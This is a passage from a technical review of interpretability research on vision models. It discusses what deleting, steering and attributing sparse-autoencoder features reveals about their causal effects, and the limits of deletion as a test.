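No deletion changed a prediction, even for the three features that seemed to belong to a single class. Deleting those three lowered the score by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.07 for the other five, but eight hand-picked features are too few to establish a pattern. The features were useful for finding regions that matter, but blurring a region removes everything in it, so the large effect of blurring can't be attributed to any one feature.

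Steering features also changes a model's predictions in some cases but not others. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set features to a very high value in every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed across thousands of concepts. Of 12,000 features in one layer, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold for a concentrated effect, and about 100 of these moved all the probability to one concept. Many of the rest had little effect or spread probability over hundreds of concepts. But suppressing selected features for land and water backgrounds improved CLIP's results on Waterbirds, so some background features affect its predictions. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) also found that amplifying a picture's active features can improve CLIP's classification, but can worsen it when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations poorly.

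### How well activity predicts effect

A feature's contribution to a class is its activity multiplied by the gradient of the class score. HiResCAM computes this product at each location. Unlike the activity alone, the contribution shows whether the feature raises or lowers the class score through the later layers.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared channels' activations with their contributions to the output on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders to find groups of channels that tend to be active together and groups that tend to contribute together. For each class, they took the group of each kind most strongly correlated with that class and deleted its main channels. In a ResNet-50, destroying accuracy on the class while sparing other classes took fewer deletions with the contribution-based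 groups.

The difference was more striking in ViT-B, a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, deleting the channels whose activity best matched a class hurt randomly chosen other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues infer that these channels represent the class but work against it. Each of the six trials used only ten classes and ten pictures per class. The advantage of contributions is also partly built in, because computing them requires the gradient of the output.

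A feature's activity predicts the size of its effect better than the direction, since deleting a more active feature removes more from the sum. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.896 between a feature's activity and the change in the output across 303 deletions in a language model. How often a feature is active appears much less informative. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.24 between this frequency and causal importance, and negative correlations for three of the four types of autoencoder it tested.

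### What a learned feature represents

A feature can be active on a patch that doesn't contain its cause, because transformers mix information from the whole picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills elsewhere caused the activity. Among the first 100 features in layer 22, they judged that about 14 were active away from their cause in this way. They also revealed patches one by one on a blank picture, and a feature's activity returned faster when the patches were ranked by their estimated influence on the feature than when they were ranked by the activity itself.

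Two features active in the same place can also represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) turns a feature up or down and decodes the altered activations into a picture. To test whether these pictures help, the researchers asked the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra which of two new photographs activated a feature more. For features of the image encoder DINOv3 on bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the photographs that activate the feature most, and 68.2% when it also saw the decoded pictures. Accuracy was 73.0% when it saw photographs with low activity instead of the decoded pictures, and 74.8% when it saw both. On ImageNet, adding the decoded pictures to the most activating photographs reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. As in the experiment with human participants,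 it was difficult to improve on well-chosen photographs.

A feature may also depend on the particular autoencoder. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired their most similar features. Li then deleted each feature in a pair and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and number of features, compared with none when Li shuffled the pairs. The effect of deleting a feature from one autoencoder is real, but another autoencoder may not contain a feature that reproduces it.

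### Whether deletion is a fair test

Deletion can put a network in a state it never enters by itself, such as having an inactive snow unit when the picture is full of snow. The replacement value matters, as it does when hiding pixels. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that many units output zero whenever their pattern is absent, so zero is an ordinary value for them. Forcing a feature to an extreme value is riskier, and Joseph and colleagues suggest this may explain some of the diffuse effects they saw.

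A control can show whether deleting units has simply broken the network. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts, accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.7 points, so the damage was specific to that class. Sharma's control, deleting a random feature, is weaker because most features are inactive at any given location, so deleting one usually changes nothing.

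Redundancy causes the opposite problem by making an effect look too small. In the example with three pixels, hiding any one of them changed nothing because the other two were enough. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in a vision model. Stopping one layer's internal settings from adapting to the picture lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, but doing this in all such layers together removed a fifth to a third of their contribution. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also describe experiments in which deleting many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly helpful, although deleting single units had not suggested this.

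Deleting a unit can also change the activity of later units. In language models, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that deleting one feature changed which later features were active in 74% to 89% of cases on five public pairs of autoencoders. These changes are part of the deletion's total effect on the output. They can't explain much of Sharma's result, because only pooling and the final classifier layers come after the deleted features. Sharma's explanation, that many features share the evidence for a class, fits better.

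Deletion also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos make this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and report that networks trained with a penalty on class selectivity did not need selectivity and sometimes performed better without it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning during the first rounds of training. But training with a penalty produces a different network, so these experiments don't identify the units behind an existing network's predictions.
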